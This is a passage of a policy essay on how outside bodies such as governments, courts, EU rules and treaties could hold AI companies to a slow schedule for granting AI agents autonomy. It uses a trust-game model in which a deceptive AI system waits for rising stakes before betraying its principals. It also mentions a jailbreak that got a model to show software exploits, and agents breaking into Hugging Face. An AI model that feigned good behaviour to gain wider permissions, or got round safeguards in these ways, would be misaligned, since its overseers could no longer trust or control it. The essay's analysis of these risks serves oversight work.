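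Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic's lead was three months, the six-week delay used up half of it. Nolan reports that the company had also already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. But Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage, though Amodei proposed new laws in the same essay and they may have been reacting to that.

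The most important doubt comes from a reader of StanislavKrym's post, who says Anthropic may have just finished pretraining a group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, it gives up almost nothing by delaying. Other readers reply that faking a pause would risk the company's reputation for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Both replies are reasonable, but the outside evaluators could get firmer evidence by asking to see whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November, and what its computers did instead.

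For now, the delay fits none of the three verdicts neatly. Anthropic held back without new evidence, which resembles stalling, but it also named a shortcoming and assigned people to work on it, which a company that was merely stalling would have no reason to do. The delay will be easier to judge in January, although Amodei has said that it could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by then. If Anthropic publishes its standard and shows that the work met it, the six weeks were part of learning. If training starts in January with no account of what improved, they were only a late start. Repeated postponements without a standard would be stalling.

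A company can keep to its schedule even if the schedule is a bad one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If they are right, Anthropic could keep every promise it made in November and still be going much too fast.

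### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is closer to a real schedule. The rule specifies how long the wait lasts, when it starts and which use it restricts, so evaluators inside the company can check whether the company kept it. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model may help to build the next. The running example gives a rough idea of the difference. With weekly periods and no test, a bad system prefers to betray at once rather than wait out the 14 days only if the stake then rises by no more than about 12%. With a 60-day wait, the limit is about 1.7 times the earlier stake, and with a 90-day wait it is about 2.4 times. Letting a model help to design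 its successors probably raises the stake by more than any of these limits.

The 14 days are useful mainly for the tests that Anthropic can run in them. If it then gives the model ten times the earlier stake, those tests would need to catch almost nine in ten bad systems. The first model whose results are unclear on the fourteenth day will be the most informative case, because the announced rule doesn't specify whether Anthropic then has to keep waiting.

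## Giving the schedule to a government or other outside body

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time. An outsider could hold a company to its schedule more firmly, as long as he doesn't want the stakes to rise as much as the company does. How firmly depends on who can delay a step, what evidence he needs, what a breach costs and who can change the rule. The main arrangements at the end of 2026 differ widely:

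| Arrangement | Who can delay a step | On what evidence | Cost of a breach | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody | A classified test of hacking ability | None | The president |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Its own assessment | Fines, or prison for wilful breaches | The Commerce Department |
| State laws in California and New York | Nobody | Mostly the company's own reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat breaches in New York | The company, the state or Congress |
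| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Company reports and its own tests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The EU's legislators |
| A lawsuit | A judge | Records and witnesses from both sides | Damages, or contempt of court | The parties, if they settle |
| US-China talks | Nobody | None agreed | None | Either government |
| California's driverless-taxi permits | Two state agencies | Crash reports and company data | Loss of the permit | The agencies |

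### An order that companies may ignore

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that invites AI companies to show the government their strongest models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies that take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

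The order rules out any licensing requirement and creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. A president could also revoke it at any time. PPC Land (2026) notes that it closely resembles a mandatory requirement from the Biden years, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

Even if every company took part, a 30-day wait would by itself justify only a small rise in the stakes. In the running example with weekly periods, a bad system would rather betray at once than wait 30 days only if the stake then rises by no more than about 29%. To justify a tenfold rise, the government would need a test that catches about 87% of bad systems. The order's test measures how well a model can hack, which reveals very little about whether it would betray the people who rely on it.

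The government finished the detailed framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. According to Fortune (2026), most of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration was declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

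Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a system that has read the test questions can prepare for them. But Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside knows which models the framework covers. Without knowing this, outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped a step.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after the order, the government stopped a release by other means. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic had given a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

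The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives David Sacks's account of the government's side, which is that the technique gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. An outsider can't easily tell who was right because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details and the government gave only verbal evidence.

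On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for its research. But nobody had said in advance what Anthropic would have to do to have the controls lifted.

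The legal basis is uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat an AI model, or remote access to one, as an export. Three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 suggested that remote access is not an export. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the department has also said that potential access to controlled information doesn't count as releasing it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter.

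Even if the courts accept this use of export controls, it is a poor fit for a schedule for autonomy. A company that could verify nationality could have kept selling the models to Americans. Under the letter, Anthropic's American staff could also keep using them inside the company, where Anthropic sees the near-term danger of sabotage.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the government had approved a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

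Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, came close to confirming it. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and hadn't needed to.

The best counterargument is that a licensing system needs a legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. It is more accurate to say that the government can delay releases as a licensing authority can, but lacks the procedures of one. A company can't look up the standard it has to meet, how long a decision will take or how to appeal. The power to delay is enough to hold up one release,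 but a slow schedule also requires companies and their AI systems to be able to predict what the government will do months later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) still called the regulatory environment ad hoc when the controls ended.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a more orderly version days before the letter arrived. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, and there would be protections against political favouritism. This would be a big improvement, but it would still limit only the release of models and not how much autonomy they have.

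### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Under both, a company that violates its own published framework also breaks the law, so they go a little further than transparency, though Amodei classes them as transparency laws.

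The framework California requires must cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight. This comes closer to addressing autonomy than anything in the federal order. But the requirement covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The coding agent in the specimen schedule, with a largest possible loss of $1 million, would fall far below that threshold.

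The company also decides what to promise. It can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the law didn't prevent the change. Anthropic had also written a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under that law.

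California can fine a company at most $1 million for a breach, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. In the running example with weekly periods, the principal stands to gain about six weeks of full-stakes income by jumping in period 2. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the fine would deter the jump only if the system brought in less than 2% of the company's revenue. New York can charge $3 million for repeat breaches. Its legislature had voted for fines of $10 million for a first breach and $30 million for repeat breaches, but the governor negotiated them down.

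Congress could override both laws. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The Trump administration would prefer a single national law. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a December 2025 order directing White House advisers to work with Congress on one, and MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) examines the blueprint that followed in March. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to. If it instead bars states from requiring more, companies may no longer have to keep even the promises they wrote themselves.

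### Europe's rules and how they moved

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model, order its withdrawal and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth. If the company were certain to pay it, this fine would deter the jump in period 2 as long as the system brought in less than about a quarter of the company's revenue.

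Under the Act, when a developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company could offer a slow schedule for autonomy this way, and could then no longer change it alone. The company probably won't offer one unless the Commission is already investigating it.

The EU has also shown that an outside holder can renegotiate a schedule. The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, including that a person must be able to intervene or stop the system. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

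The delay had a good reason, since the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The Commission had first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, or on the later dates if they still weren't. But a delay also suited the companies and the governments that hoped for faster growth, and the job applicants couldn't veto it.

The change was at least slow and public. It took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, while an AI company can rewrite its policy in a day. In the running example with weekly periods, a bad system would wait 35 weeks at its present stake only if the stake would then rise roughly twentyfold or more. A legislature that needs that long to loosen a rule could keep to a schedule fairly well, though less well if everyone learns to expect a postponement.

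### What a court can do

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years. But the court can make OpenAI hand over internal records, which may show what the company knew about its safeguards and when.

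If California wins, AI companies will expect to pay for more of the harm their systems do. In the trust game, this raises c, which makes the schedule that holds without a commitment start lower and take longer. But it wouldn't deter a jump in the plan where all bad agents leave in period 1, because a principal who is sure her agent is good doesn't expect to pay any damages.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that they want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. To sue under the main law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. This used to be a serious obstacle for nonprofits, but in 2023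 the state's Supreme Court ruled that staff time an organisation diverted to fight the practice can count as such a loss.

I would not expect

 a judge to go that far. He would have to define the frontier, and a plain order to stop would not say what the companies must do before they can start again. The nonprofits also cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If such warnings help to win lawsuits, executives may stop giving them.

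The plaintiffs in either case could settle, taking money or weaker promises and dropping the rest. A settlement is harder to undo if the judge turns it into a court order, because the two sides need the judge's permission to change it.

### Agreements among companies and between states

AI companies could also agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. There is reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

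Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, but its answer doesn't stop private parties from suing. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the government could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would not need an agreement.

Companies can more safely agree on how to measure a danger than on how fast to go. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about jailbreak severity.

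Any agreement also needs checking, which is harder for autonomy than for training. A large training run needs a huge data centre, so inspectors know where to look and can count the chips. A change in an agent's permissions may be a single line in a settings file. Inspectors would need records of each agent's access on days the company didn't choose. If a company exceeds its limit on one day in twenty, inspectors who check 20 random days have a 64% chance of catching it. With 45 days, the chance is 90%.

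The United States and China are far from such an arrangement. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

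Neither government has accepted a limit that the other could accuse it of breaking. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, since governments that want to agree on mutual limits later will need a way to tell each other what went wrong. "Human control" could become a real limit if the two sides defined it by a maximum time that a system may run between human checks.

### California's driverless taxis

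California already runs a system of staged permission for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's cars may drive with a safety driver, then without one, and then commercially. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers, at first for free and later for a fare. The agencies can limit the places, hours, speeds and weather, so they can raise the stake in fairly small steps. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went up and down these steps in San Francisco:

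| Date | What Cruise could do |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Test cars with nobody at the wheel |
| June 2021 | Give the public free driverless rides |
| June 2022 | Charge for driverless rides in part of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour |
| August 10, 2023 | Charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour |
| August 18, 2023 | Run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, half as many as before |
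| October 24, 2023 | Drive only with a safety driver |

The commission approved the big step on August 10 by three votes to one, over the objections of the city's fire chief. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the motor vehicle department had the company halve its fleet. On October 2 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

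The fines came to about $2 million, a trivial sum beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its driverless permits did Cruise far more harm. It never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had received the same extension on the same day and kept its permits. At the end of 2025, Waymo was the only company that could charge for driverless rides in California, while Tesla still needed a person at the wheel. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a formal notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so the agencies depend less on what companies choose to report.

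AI agents would need a stricter version, because an agent might behave well in order to get a wider permit. Cars don't have that motive, so millions of miles without a serious crash are good evidence that a car is safe. For AI agents, the agencies would have to add audits designed to provoke misconduct.

### Capture, slow regulators and rivals abroad

An outside body is little use if the companies capture it. One of the three commissioners who voted for Cruise's extension had been a lawyer for the company. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that Washington's unpublished rules favour the big companies that have read them. Politicians can capture a regulator too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, are reporting informally to a White House office. The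 Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives his own party early access to the best models before an election and shuts out the other party.

The American government isn't neutral about the pace either, because the June order lists the rapid deployment of the best and most secure AI among its aims. But the company has a stronger interest in moving faster than the schedule allows, so the danger of capture is a reason to divide the power rather than leave it with the company. The Center proposes mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and a possible override by Congress. California's taxi permits already divide the power sensibly. Both agencies had to agree before Cruise could expand, but either could make Cruise stop, and the motor vehicle department cut the fleet eight days after the commission voted for expansion.

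Critics also say that regulators are too slow and know too little. Amodei concedes that they often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, partly because experts tend to underestimate exponential trends until it is too late. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blames a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he calls an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. The Fable episode supports his view. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's testing centre is responsible for assessing such risks. Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government withdrew a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, though they may have reached that view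 only after the withdrawal.

A slow regulator does less harm when running a schedule than in most kinds of regulation. Delaying the next step reduces the company's income, but it also makes waiting less attractive to a bad system. The regulator has to act quickly only when cutting the stake. If the government lacks the expertise to test systems itself, it could license private testers and inspect their work, as Amodei suggests. It should probably choose and pay the testers itself, because a tester who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

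The remaining objection is that foreign rivals won't wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could slow innovation and let Chinese companies win. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. American agencies therefore can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

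This is a strong argument against a national limit on building AI, but a weaker one against a limit on autonomy. A country can decide how much any AI system may do unsupervised within its borders, whoever built it, just as California can require a permit for a driverless taxi from anywhere. Foreign companies that want to sell there then have to follow the same schedule, though the rule would not restrain them elsewhere. It would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, but much easier to enforce against banks, hospitals and power companies, where a betrayal could do the most damage and inspectors already visit.
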